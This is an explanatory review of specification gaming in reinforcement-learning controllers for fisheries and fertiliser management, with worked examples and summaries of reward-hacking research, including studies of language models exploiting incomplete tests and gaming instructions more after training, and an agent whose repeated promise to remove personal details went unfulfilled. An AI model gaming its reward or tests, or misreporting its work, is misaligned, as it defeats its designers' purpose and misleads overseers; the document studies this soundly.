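# Specification gaming by autonomous controllers of slow-feedback ecological systems

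## What these controllers do and why their feedback is slow

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Researchers know it best from video games and simulated robots, where anyone watching the screen can see the problem within minutes. Nobody can see it that quickly in a greenhouse, an irrigated field or a fishery. A controller in these settings is software that can repeatedly set the heating, the watering or the year's catch limit without a person making each decision. Its designers want a true outcome such as lasting yield, fertile soil or a healthy fish stock, which can take anywhere from a season to decades to show. They therefore train and judge the controller on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true outcome.

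Most of the research uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For example, a controller might dose a maize field with nitrogen fertiliser. Each week it receives a few observations, such as the size of the crop and the recent rain, and picks a dose of 0, 20, 40 or 60 kilograms per hectare. It receives the yield only at harvest, after twenty weeks. A formula then turns the yield into a numerical reward, such as the value of the grain minus the cost of the fertiliser. Training makes the doses that came before a high reward more likely and the others less likely, and the season starts again.

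The rule that maps each week's observations to a dose is the policy. One run from sowing to harvest is an episode. The field itself is nearly always a simulator, a computer model of the crop and its soil. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, give the general form. At step t the controller observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t), and the system moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, which designers usually discount:

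E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here γ is a number at or just below one that shrinks later rewards. Even a γ close to one can leave rewards a decade away with almost no weight in the objective. With a weekly γ of 0.99, a harvest twenty weeks away keeps about 82% of its weight, and a harvest ten years away keeps about half of one percent.

Even the yield is only a proxy, because a crop can live partly on nitrogen that earlier seasons left in the soil. That reserve is a slow stock, meaning it changes over seasons or years and supports later output. A harvest can therefore be good while the reserve is shrinking.

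### Fast actions, late answers

The feedback delay is the time between an action and a trustworthy measurement of its effect on the true outcome. On an ordinary grain farm, even feedback on yield can take months. AgriNews' *‘The last shot’* (2026) reports that Brandon Wessels, who farms in northern Illinois, gave his corn its last nitrogen of the year in early July. AgriNews' *‘A great run’ for harvest* (2026) reports that Clay Geyer, who farms in northern Indiana, had finished harvest by 5 November. These are different farms, but a gap of up to four months is ordinary for the region, and feedback on the soil takes longer.

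Irrigation decisions are made more often, but potatoes are still harvested only once a year. Potato News Today's *Can a digital twin support potato irrigation without permanent field sensors?* (2026) describes AGORÀ, a tool that combines crop, soil and weather data, updates its advice to potato growers every day and predicts water needs up to three days ahead.

The intervals below are rough, and the crop, the species and the money available for measurement all move them.

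| System | How often the controller acts | When the true outcome can be known |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse climate and harvest | Every few minutes to every hour | At harvest: weeks for lettuce, months for tomatoes |
| Irrigation | About daily | End of season for yield; years for salt build-up in the soil |
| Nitrogen | Weekly in the example above; a few doses a season on many farms | Up to about four months after the last dose for yield; years for the soil's reserve |
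| Fishing quotas | Once a year | Several years, when the fish spawned under a quota are large enough to count |
| Groundwater | Daily to seasonal pumping decisions | Years to decades |
| Soil carbon | A few times a season, through tillage, cover crops and residues | Often five to ten years or more, because a year's change is small next to the variation within one field |

The table shows two different difficulties. A greenhouse controller that acts every five minutes takes about 43,000 actions in a five-month tomato crop before anyone can total the harvest, and the total gives almost no information about which actions helped. A soil carbon controller acts rarely, but a person might see only three or four reliable results in a career.

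Real fields cannot supply enough experience to train a controller by reinforcement learning (RL). A nitrogen controller that chooses among four doses in each of twenty weeks has about a trillion possible schedules, and each field provides only one training episode per season. If training needs ten thousand episodes, a modest number for RL, it would take ten thousand years on a single field. Adding fields helps less than their number suggests, because neighbouring fields share the same drought or wet spring. A hundred fields in one year therefore provide much less information than a hundred independent seasons.

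Because feedback from real fields is slow, designers train these controllers in simulators, where a season can pass in seconds and a ruined crop costs nothing. *Current applications and potential future directions of reinforcement learning-based Digital Twins* (Goldenits, Mallinger and colleagues, 2024), a review of RL in agriculture, recommends simulation when changes would take a long time to observe or when mistakes, such as bad irrigation, would be expensive. It adds that the results carry over to a real farm only as far as the model resembles it.

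In the fishery that Chapman and colleagues describe, the controller sets a quota each simulated year, anywhere from zero to twice the stock's carrying capacity (the population that the waters can sustain). The simulator returns the size of the fish population as the new state and the realised harvest as the reward. After training, managers would observe the real stock and look up the policy's quota for it. In the simulator the controller can receive the exact number of fish, which no fisheries agency ever has. The model may also include only the one species, and Chapman and colleagues point out that a state describing the wider ecosystem would lead to a different policy, even with the same choice of quotas. Fisheries managers have long followed a similar loop by hand, called adaptive management, in which they act, measure the result and revise their approach about once a year.

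### Gaming, bad rewards and poor policies

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block upside down instead. They use "specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward formula, so they also count a simulated robot that exploited faulty simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

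A policy can perform badly without gaming its reward. Suppose the nitrogen controller applies a lot of fertiliser in the first week, loses most of it to rain and produces a small crop. The yield and the reward are both low, so more training should improve the policy.

Now suppose the formula rewards this year's grain yield and penalises fertiliser use, and the controller learns to apply very little fertiliser and let the crop use nutrients already in the soil. The reward is high, but the soil gets poorer, which agronomists call soil mining. It is hard to find a trick here, because the controller is faithfully following a badly chosen reward. The designers could have predicted this by reading their own formula, and a farm manager on the same bonus would be tempted to do the same.

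Whether soil mining is specification gaming depends on what the designers wanted, which people often leave unwritten. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a misspecified task rather than to the learning algorithm. By their definition, soil mining is gaming if the designers wanted fertile soil and failed to say so. If they wanted only one profitable season, as a tenant might in the last year of a lease, the same policy is a success. Krakovna and colleagues also concede that they have no objective way to tell whether an unexpected solution is a welcome discovery or a cheat.

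A workable convention is to give "gaming" a narrow sense and a broad one. A climate controller that exploits an error in its greenhouse simulator is gaming in the narrow sense, since nobody who read the reward formula would have expected it. Soil mining, damage that occurs after a training episode ends, and water savings that disappear once someone measures more of the system are gaming only in the broad sense, because the designers specified the objective badly and the controller did what it rewarded. When readings stay high while a crop or fish stock declines, "gaming" fits if the controller's own actions made the readings misleading, but if they were a poor guide all along, whoever chose them is at fault.

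Distinguishing a poor policy from gaming matters in practice because more training fixes a poor policy but tends to make gaming worse. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. Designers can tell which is happening when the outcome appears quickly, but when it is slow, they see the reward rise in both cases and have to wait.

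Controllers learn slowly from a single reward at harvest, so designers are also tempted to add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, is a known source of trouble. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted a fast finish and added a reward for hitting green blocks on the course, but the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks. A weekly bonus for greener leaves could similarly reward adding nitrogen that adds colour but no grain. A safe form, potential-based shaping, gives every state a score and rewards only the (discounted) change in that score from one step to the next, so a boat that circles back loses what it gained on the way round. But this protects only the designers' original objective, so if that objective omits the soil, shaping won't correct the omission.

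### How far deployment has gone

The controllers with the slowest feedback have seen little practical use. In 2022 Chapman and colleagues described RL in environmental decisions as mostly proposed and seldom implemented. Goldenits and colleagues screened the first 200 of more than 17,000 search results and kept 71 papers published since 2020. By far the largest group concerned robotics, where feedback arrives in seconds, and drones were the most common subject. They also relay an earlier review's reasons for the limited use of RL in crop management: scarce data, goals that differ between users, and the serious consequences of a wrong action where food is at stake. Greenhouses are the main exception, since teams in competitions at Wageningen University in the Netherlands have used algorithms to control real cucumber and tomato crops since 2018. In open fields, a tool like AGORÀ gives advice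 and the grower decides. A 2026 assessment in Italy compared AGORÀ's recommendations with the irrigation growers carried out.

By late 2026, hobbyists can set up a general-purpose language model to take charge of plants in a weekend. Unlike the nitrogen controller, these agents are given their objective as an instruction in ordinary words, and their policy comes from general training rather than from thousands of simulated seasons. They learn nothing from a bad harvest unless somebody feeds the result back to them.

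Tomatoes are the most popular crop for these projects. Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* profiles Martin DeVido of Boise, Idaho, who plants the seedlings and leaves the watering to Anthropic's model Claude, which uses soil moisture, leaf temperature and a camera. Bos (2026), in *An Interactive Tomato Farm Overseen By AI*, describes Gerd Nicolay's farm, where a "council" of four models looks after each plant and visitors to a website can recommend actions. Colorado State University has designed a project closer to an experiment, using potted tomatoes at urban farms between Denver and Fort Collins. An urban farmer waters one plant and AI waters the other, both using the same kind of soil sensors. Hobby projects usually lack such a comparison, and without one a healthy tomato is weak evidence that the controller works well, since tomatoes often do well under indifferent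 care.

Javier de la Torre's garden shows how proxies accumulate. *I gave an agent a lakehouse and control of my garden* (de la Torre, 2026), subtitled "how to produce a €60 lettuce", describes how he set aside about two square metres for cabbage, broccoli, lettuce and spinach, and asked Claude how deep to make the bed, which soil to buy, how far apart to plant and how much to water. He thought a fixed schedule of ten minutes every second day was crude, so he bought a soil-moisture sensor. Then he wondered about dew and bought a leaf-wetness sensor, and went on to measure temperature, rain, sunlight and wind. He ended up with eleven sensors, a camera, an old phone and an agent that does the watering. All of these instruments give readings within minutes, but none of them measures the lettuce itself.

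"Farmer Fred" is more ambitious. The entrepreneur Seth Goldstein set it up on 22 January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after the investor Fred Wilson told him that AI could write code but could not affect the physical world. According to *Can AI Grow Corn?* (Xu, 2026), its task was to coordinate farmers, truckers and market staff so that it could sell sweet corn at the Union Square Greenmarket in New York by 2 August. The variety takes 80 days to grow, so it had to be sown by about the middle of May. When Xu wrote her account in spring, the agent had emailed landowners, farmers and research institutes, run more than a hundred daily checks and spent $12.99 on a web domain. The seeds had been planted after a month of trouble with the weather.

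The agent's website claimed full autonomy, but the agent corrected this by email, telling Xu that Goldstein and two colleagues, one of whom works a family farm in Iowa, were the real authorities. Goldstein was also copied in on every message she received. When Xu's email appeared on the project's public website, the agent promised three times to remove it, but traces of her contact details stayed up. She could check that promise by reloading a page. The agent's written constitution also commits it to "regenerative agriculture" and "sustainable practices", which can't be checked that way. The corn had a deadline of 2 August, but assessing the soil would take years of sampling.

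## How damage builds up before the outcome is measured

A small worked example shows how a controller can earn the highest possible reward for a decade while it destroys the stock it harvests. Suppose a bay can support at most 1,000 tonnes of fish. If B is the stock in tonnes, then in one year it grows by

0.5 · B · (1 − B/1000)

A small stock adds few tonnes a year because few fish are breeding, and so does a stock close to 1,000 tonnes, because food and space run short. Growth peaks halfway, at 500 tonnes, where it is 0.5 × 500 × 0.5 = 125 tonnes a year. A fleet that takes 125 tonnes a year from a stock of 500 tonnes keeps the stock at that size. This is the largest catch that can last, and fisheries scientists call it the maximum sustainable yield.

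The bay's fish stock starts at 500 tonnes. Each year the stock grows before the fleet fishes, so it reaches 625 tonnes before the first catch. A controller sets the quota each year and receives that year's catch as its reward, as in the simulated fishery that Chapman and colleagues describe. If training counted only one year at a time and the quota had no limit, the controller would learn to take all 625 tonnes at once, and everyone would notice. Suppose instead that the boats can land at most 150 tonnes a year. The controller then learns to take 150 tonnes, only 25 more than the bay can sustain.

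| Year | Growth (t) | Catch (t) | Stock at year's end (t) | Total catch so far (t) | Total catch at 125 t a year (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 150 | 475 | 150 | 125 |
| 3 | 124 | 150 | 423 | 450 | 375 |
| 5 | 120 | 150 | 365 | 750 | 625 |
| 8 | 103 | 150 | 245 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 76 | 150 | 114 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| 11 | 50 | 150 | 14 | 1,650 | 1,375 |
| 12 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 1,671 | 1,500 |
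| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,671 | 1,625 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,671 | 1,750 |

The fleet lands its full 150 tonnes a year for eleven years, lands 21 tonnes in the twelfth, and then has nothing left to catch. The reward stays the same for those eleven years, so anyone who watches only the reward has no reason to worry. Meanwhile, the stock shrinks at an increasing rate, because each tonne lost also reduces the next year's growth. It loses 135 tonnes in the first five years and about 250 in the next five.

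Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that many cases of reward hacking arise because people misjudge how small rewards add up over time. Here, an extra 25 tonnes a year is enough to empty the bay, but it lowers the stock by only 5% in the first year, which is less than the usual error in a survey of wild fish.

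A trial of the two policies gives the wrong answer unless it lasts at least fourteen years. A cautious agency that extended its trial from five years to ten would become more confident in the wrong policy, because the ruinous policy's lead grows from 125 tonnes to 250 over that time. The lead is greatest in year eleven, just before the collapse.

Stopping the overfishing late also loses much more catch than stopping it early. In the next table, the agency closes the fishery until the stock is back at 500 tonnes, and in the last year of the closure the boats may take whatever exceeds 500. The final column compares the total catch, including the extra fish from the years of overfishing, with a steady 125 tonnes a year over the same period.

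| Fishing stops after | Stock at that point (t) | Years to regain 500 t | Net catch lost (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 365 | 2 | 19 |
| Year 10 | 114 | 5 | 322 |
| Year 11 | 14 | 10 | 968 |

An agency that acts after five years loses almost nothing. One more season of fishing between years ten and eleven doubles the length of the closure and triples the loss. The formula probably underestimates both for agencies that act late, because under it even a tiny stock grows by nearly half each year, and a badly depleted wild stock may not grow that fast.

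The maximum sustainable yield is itself a risky quota. Suppose the agency believes the stock is 500 tonnes when it is 450, and fixes the annual catch at 125 tonnes. Growth is then 123.75 tonnes, slightly less than the catch, and the boats land their full quota for 38 years before the stock collapses. An error of that size is easy to make. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024), for example, the simulated manager has only imperfect measurements of the total stock and the average weight of a fish.

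A safer rule, called constant escapement, leaves a fixed amount of fish in the water and takes only the surplus. In the bay, a fleet that always left 500 tonnes would catch 74 tonnes in the first year, starting from a stock of 450 tonnes, and 125 tonnes a year after that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021) compares this rule, which is optimal in a textbook fishery, with the policy learned by a controller trained to maximise discounted catch over the long run. The learned policy deviated from the rule most at very large stock sizes, which the simulations rarely reached. The study also applied the learned policy to the history of a real fishery where the stock had fallen steadily while harvests came down only slowly. The policy would have closed that fishery until the fish recovered. Reinforcement learning need not empty the bay, and human managers can deplete a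 fishery without it; the outcome depends on whether the objective counts the later years.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, published what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. They compare policies two at a time. Let J_proxy(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the proxy, and J_true(π) its total under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are any policies π and π′ for which

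J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy and a true reward are unhackable if improving the proxy can never make the true result worse. In the bay, they are hackable if the proxy is total catch over ten years and the true reward is total catch over thirty. A target of 150 tonnes a year yields 1,500 tonnes over ten years, compared with 1,250 for a target of 125. Over thirty years, the higher target yields 1,671 tonnes, compared with 3,750 for the lower one.

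Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot can ignore the kitchen, but it never prefers one clean room to two. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen together, so the reward is hackable. Roughly, an omission is safe in this example if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing that remains. The ten-year score for the bay omits twenty years of fishing, so it falls far short of that condition.

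Their main theorem says that examples like the harmless one are rare. It applies whenever a controller can mix its actions in any proportion, for instance by choosing 150 tonnes with a probability of 30% and 125 tonnes otherwise. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same score and so is useless for training. The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum,

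J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F_π(s, a)

where F_π(s, a) is how often, with discounting, the policy reaches state s and takes action a there. Both rewards are therefore linear in the same visit counts. One can picture two sets of straight, parallel contour lines drawn over the same map. Unless the two slopes rise in exactly the same direction, a walker can always find a path that goes up one and down the other. Considering only policies that already score close to the best does not remove the problem.

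Skalse and colleagues prove that, for almost any finite list of policies, some proxy differs from the true reward, is still informative and cannot be hacked. A fisheries agency that lets software choose among five agreed harvest rules is therefore in a better position than one that lets it set any quota, although the agency still has to find such a proxy.

The definition is too strict to be much use as a warning, because almost every practical proxy fails it. It counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, even if training would never come near either one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

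### Why a sensible proxy stops working

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from how designers choose a proxy in the first place. Designers have some ordinary pattern of behaviour in mind, such as how people currently drive or fish, and pick a measure that goes up and down with the true goal under that behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues call the ordinary behaviour the base policy. A proxy reward R̃ is correlated with the true reward R if, over the states and actions that the base policy produces,

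r = E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ_R̃ · (R − mean of R)/σ_R ] > 0

This is the usual correlation coefficient, with the means and the standard deviations σ also computed under the base policy. Hacking then means that a policy π, optimised for the proxy, achieves less true reward than the base policy did:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Suppose that before the controller took over, the bay's managers cut the quota whenever fish were scarce. In their records, large catches go with large stocks only because of those cuts, but the pattern makes catch look like a good measure of the fishery's health. The controller takes 150 tonnes from a shrinking stock, a combination that appears nowhere in the records.

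In general, the correlation between proxy and true reward fails under optimisation because it describes only the situations the base policy visits. Training favours high proxy reward in any situation, whether or not the true reward is also high there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) shows that in the worst case, the true reward can be arbitrarily bad in situations the base policy never visits, because the correlation puts no limit on it there.

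Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated environments. In each one, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a reasonable base policy, but a policy trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, a few automated cars among human drivers earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles. Higher speed usually means shorter commutes, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely, and the penalty for commuting time became about 25 times as large. In a toy world, a robot watering tomatoes could also collect proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered. Its true reward fell from 5.86 to 2.35.

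Of the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the one on insulin dosing is closest to the fishery. The proxy gave weight to saving money on insulin, while the true reward was the patient's health. A policy could choose doses only slightly smaller than the base policy's and still push blood glucose far outside the healthy range, because the small differences accumulated. The quota in the bay is likewise only a fifth above the sustainable one. Because small differences can accumulate, Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising a controller for reaching unusual states as well as for taking unusual actions.

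The definition gives an awkward result when the existing management is bad. If the earlier managers of the bay had taken 175 tonnes a year, they would have emptied it in the seventh year, after a total catch of about 1,216 tonnes. The controller takes 150 tonnes a year and catches 1,671 tonnes before the bay is empty. Because this is an improvement on those managers, the definition doesn't count it as hacking, even though the controller also empties the bay. Many real stocks have a history of overfishing, so an agency that uses this test should compare the controller with a policy it would be content to continue.

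### More capable controllers and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether better controllers make specification gaming worse. They wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for simulators of traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, blood glucose and the Atari game Riverraid, and trained neural networks of very different sizes on them. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, which they call a phase transition. In the traffic simulator, for example, larger networks learned to block the on-ramp with the controlled car, while small ones let it merge.

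Longer training on the Atari game raised both rewards for a while, but then the true reward fell as the proxy continued to rise. In traffic, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy about the same. The two rewards remained positively correlated in most cases, even for the trained policies, so a positive correlation is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three kinds. In one kind, errors of scope, the proxy measures the right thing but over too small an area or, as with a ten-year score for a fishery, too short a time.

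These results are now historical, and one of the five failures is debatable because it depends on which reward the researchers chose to treat as the true one. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's expected costs as the true reward and medical risk as the proxy, so a network that protected the patient better but used more insulin counted as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same kind of simulator with health as the true reward.

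Research on language models from 2025 and 2026 supports the finding about training more strongly than the finding about size. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained model gamed its instructions more often, by 32% to 170%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version with further reinforcement learning.

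The pattern of a rise followed by a collapse reappeared when Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. Its score on those tests climbed to 0.86, while its score on the complete set rose to 0.49 at around step 100 of training and then fell to 0.12. Anyone who had checked both scores at step 100 would have seen them rising and concluded that the proxy was working.

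Newer results conflict on whether larger models game their rewards more. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), larger models and models specialised in coding were more prone to exploit their tests. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that larger models gamed the reward less when trained to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their simplest reward scored only the form of the response and favoured refusals. The share of responses that hacked it fell from 42.6% in a 2-billion-parameter model to 18.3% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Even so, the largest model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. When the reward also checked the content of the answer, even the smallest model improved on average.

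*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of each feature and hidden tests that used the features together. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores could not show which programs worked when their features were combined. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, but none eliminated it, and giving the agents more attempts did not reliably help. The gap also grew with program length, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase among the worst tenth of runs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend in hacking by model release date. It did find a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had merely moved to harder tasks.

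These findings plausibly differ because a good policy can reach the best proxy score in some tasks but not in others. In *SpecBench*, a correct program passes every visible test, so a stronger model can get full marks without gaming the tests. In the bay, a sustainable policy can earn at most 125 tonnes a year, so a better controller will only reach 150 more reliably, by fishing unsustainably. Where no good policy can reach the best score, the pattern that Pan and colleagues found in 2022 is probably the better guide.

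### What delay adds

None of these experiments involved a delay, and the researchers could compare the proxy with a measure of the true result at any time. The basic failure therefore doesn't require a delay. It occurs when a reward omits something, training finds policies for which the omission matters, and the true result drops, sometimes suddenly. If a city's traffic controller blocked an on-ramp, the drivers stuck on it would complain within the hour, but nobody complains about a depleted fish stock while the boats are still coming home full.

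Changing the reward in the bay helps separate the two problems. Suppose the controller's reward is the year's catch plus any increase in the stock, or minus any decrease. In the first year, catching 150 tonnes scores 125, because the stock falls by 25, and the sustainable catch of 125 tonnes also scores 125. The sustainable policy is ahead from the second year on. The new reward therefore ranks the policies correctly in year two instead of year fourteen, so most of the delay came from leaving the stock out of the reward.

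The rest of the wait is harder to remove. After five years the totals under the new formula are 615 and 625, a difference of less than 2%. An agency would need to count its fish far more precisely than any survey can to be sure which policy was better. The totals are so close because overfishing at first mostly turns stock into catch, tonne for tonne. The real loss is the growth those fish would have provided later. Better measurement also can't speed up the recovery. If a perfect survey detected the overfishing at the end of year ten, the bay would still need five years without fishing.

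Delay also prevents designers from fixing a bad reward in the usual way, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe as writing a reward, training a controller, watching what it does, editing the reward and trying again. A simulator speeds up this loop, but the designer sees the mistake only if the simulated run is long enough to include the collapse. In the bay itself, one pass through the loop takes twelve years, and by then there are no fish left with which to test a corrected reward.

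## Rewards that omit soil fertility: nitrogen fertilisation

In the fishery example, counting changes in the stock made the reward rank the two policies correctly. Agronomists have a rough equivalent for a field, the nitrogen balance, which compares the nitrogen that reaches a crop with the nitrogen that leaves in the grain. They calculate two figures from it, nitrogen use efficiency (NUE) and surplus:

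NUE = N_out / N_in

surplus = N_in − N_out

N_out is the nitrogen in the harvested grain, and N_in is the nitrogen in the fertiliser, the seed, and the rain and dust that fall on the field. Suppose a wheat farmer applies 220 kilograms of fertiliser nitrogen per hectare (kg/ha), and the seed, rain and dust add another 20. If the grain contains 187, the efficiency is 187/240, or 0.78, and the surplus is 240 − 187, or 53 kg/ha.

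A low efficiency means that most of the nitrogen did not reach the grain, and much of it may end up in rivers or the air. *Nitrogen Use Efficiency (NUE)* (Oenema, Brentrup and colleagues, 2015) gives 0.5 to 0.9 as the desirable range and associates higher values with soil mining, in which crops deplete the nitrogen stored in the soil. The upper limit is below 1 because every field loses some nitrogen to rain and to soil bacteria that turn it into gas. If the grain takes 95 of every 100 kilograms supplied, the other five will rarely cover those losses, and the rest comes from the soil's own nitrogen.

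Oenema and colleagues wrote for the EU Nitrogen Expert Panel, which the trade body Fertilizers Europe convened, and fertiliser makers have an interest in warnings against using too little nitrogen. But the European Commission gives the same warning when efficiency is close to or above 1.0. The panel calls its numbers illustrative because they vary with soil, climate and crop, and it recommends considering efficiency together with the nitrogen surplus and the size of the harvest.

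Most European farmland has a nitrogen surplus rather than a deficit. Fertilizers Europe's *Required changes in nitrogen inputs and nitrogen use efficiencies* puts the EU's average nitrogen use efficiency at 61%, and says it would have to reach 72% to protect surface water at current yields. Understandably, people who design rewards for fertiliser controllers have worried mainly about excess nitrogen.

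### Four rewards for one wheat field

In *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning* (2025), Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues trained controllers on four rewards and tested them on the same simulated field of winter wheat. They simulated the field with WOFOST, a crop model that the EU uses to forecast yields, and took its parameters from field experiments in the Netherlands. A program called CropGym connected the model to the learning algorithm. Each week the controller received twenty quantities describing the crop, soil and weather, and picked a nitrogen dose between 0 and 80 kg/ha.

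The controllers were trained for three million weekly steps in one-season episodes, each with artificial weather and a random starting amount of nitrogen in the soil. They were tested on real weather from 1983 to 2021. During training, the Lagrangian method applied an adjustable penalty to discourage the controllers from fertilising more than four times a season, and from fertilising before the crop emerged or after it flowered.

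The oldest of the four rewards comes from *CropGym* (2021), which introduced the program:

R_t = (grain growth in week t) − (growth without fertiliser) − 10 · N_t

N_t is the fertiliser applied, and the middle term is the growth of an unfertilised crop in the same weather. All quantities are in kilograms per hectare, so a kilogram of fertiliser has to add at least ten kilograms of grain to be worth applying.

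The second reward subtracts leaching, which is the washing of nitrate below the reach of the roots. Baja and colleagues adapted it from work including Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*:

R_t = 0.2 · Y − N_t − 5 · L_t

L_t is the nitrogen leached, and the yield Y is included only at harvest. A third reward is profit, the value of the grain minus the cost of the fertiliser at 2020 Dutch prices.

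The new reward, which Baja and colleagues designed to prevent both pollution and soil mining, scores the nitrogen balance itself. The controller receives it once, at harvest:

R = φ_NUE · φ_surplus + yield bonus

φ_NUE = clip(1 − (|NUE − 0.7| − 0.2), 0, 1)

φ_surplus = clip(1 − (|surplus − 20| − 20)/100, 0, 1)

Here "clip" keeps each factor between 0 and 1. The first factor is 1 when efficiency is between 0.5 and 0.9, and falls by 0.1 for every 0.1 outside that range. The second is 1 when the surplus is between 0 and 40 kg/ha, and falls by 0.1 for every 10 kg/ha outside that range. Baja and colleagues chose this upper limit, which is stricter than the panel's 80 kg/ha. The yield bonus, usually between 0 and 1, applies only when both factors equal 1, so the controller can't earn it by raising yield in ways that harm the soil.

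The table gives the medians. "Standard practice" is a fixed schedule of three doses. "Known weather" is an optimiser that maximises the new reward and is given the whole season's weather in advance, which no farmer has.

| Reward or baseline | Fertiliser (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Efficiency | Surplus (kg/ha) | Leaching and gas losses (kg/ha) | Profit (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative yield | 210 | 9.61 | 0.79 | 50 | 48 | 1,460 |
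| Yield minus fertiliser and leaching | 140 | 9.05 | 1.07 | −11 | 35 | 1,390 |
| Profit | 290 | 9.93 | 0.61 | 120 | 46 | 1,490 |
| Nitrogen balance | 190 | 9.43 | 0.87 | 27 | 43 | 1,440 |
| Standard practice | 220 | 9.61 | 0.78 | 53 | 45 | 1,490 |
| Known weather | 202 | 9.73 | 0.83 | 40 | 38 | 1,490 |

The profit controller applied 290 kg/ha of fertiliser, compared with 220 kg/ha in standard practice, and made the same profit. Wheat yields level off at high doses, so the extra grain roughly covers the cost of the extra fertiliser. A reward based only on profit is therefore nearly the same at both doses, although the nitrogen surplus more than doubles.

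For the three older rewards, Baja and colleagues also added penalties intended to keep efficiency and surplus within the target ranges, which complicates the comparison. As printed, the penalties equal 1 inside the range and 0 outside, which would punish a controller for meeting the target. This may be a misprint, but if the training worked this way, the penalties could have caused some of the bad balances. The network that predicted the penalties was also inaccurate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether limits on efficiency and surplus can work, and the reward formulas may not explain all the differences in the table.

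### How a leaching penalty leads to soil mining

Wu and colleagues included the leaching penalty partly because leaching degrades soil. In the Dutch tests, the controller with this penalty lost the least nitrogen and was the only one with a median efficiency above 0.9. The arithmetic of its reward may explain this high efficiency.

Each test season starts with 70 kg/ha of nitrate in the soil, which the crop can use without penalty. The reward subtracts one point per kilogram of fertiliser, plus five more for each kilogram that leaches, and adds 0.2 points per kilogram of grain. A kilogram of fertiliser must therefore add five kilograms of grain to offset its penalty if none of it leaches, and thirty if all of it does. The first doses of the season easily add that much, but later doses add less and less, so eventually the controller scores higher by stopping.

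The medians give a rough idea of where that point is. Standard practice applies 80 kg/ha more than this controller and harvests about 560 kg/ha more grain. The extra grain adds 112 points and the extra fertiliser subtracts 80, so without a leaching penalty the larger dose would score 32 points higher. But standard practice also loses about 10 kg/ha more nitrogen. If all of that leaches, the penalty is 51 points, and the smaller dose scores 19 points higher. Some of the nitrogen is lost as gas, which the formula does not penalise, and differences between medians are only approximate. Still, the leaching penalty is large enough to change which dose scores higher.

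A crop that receives less fertiliser still needs nitrogen, so it takes more from the soil. Fertiliser, seed and air supplied about 160 kg/ha of nitrogen, and the grain removed about 170. Depleting soil nitrogen can raise the controller's reward in two ways, because it saves fertiliser and because the roots absorb nitrate that might otherwise leach and incur a penalty of five points per kilogram.

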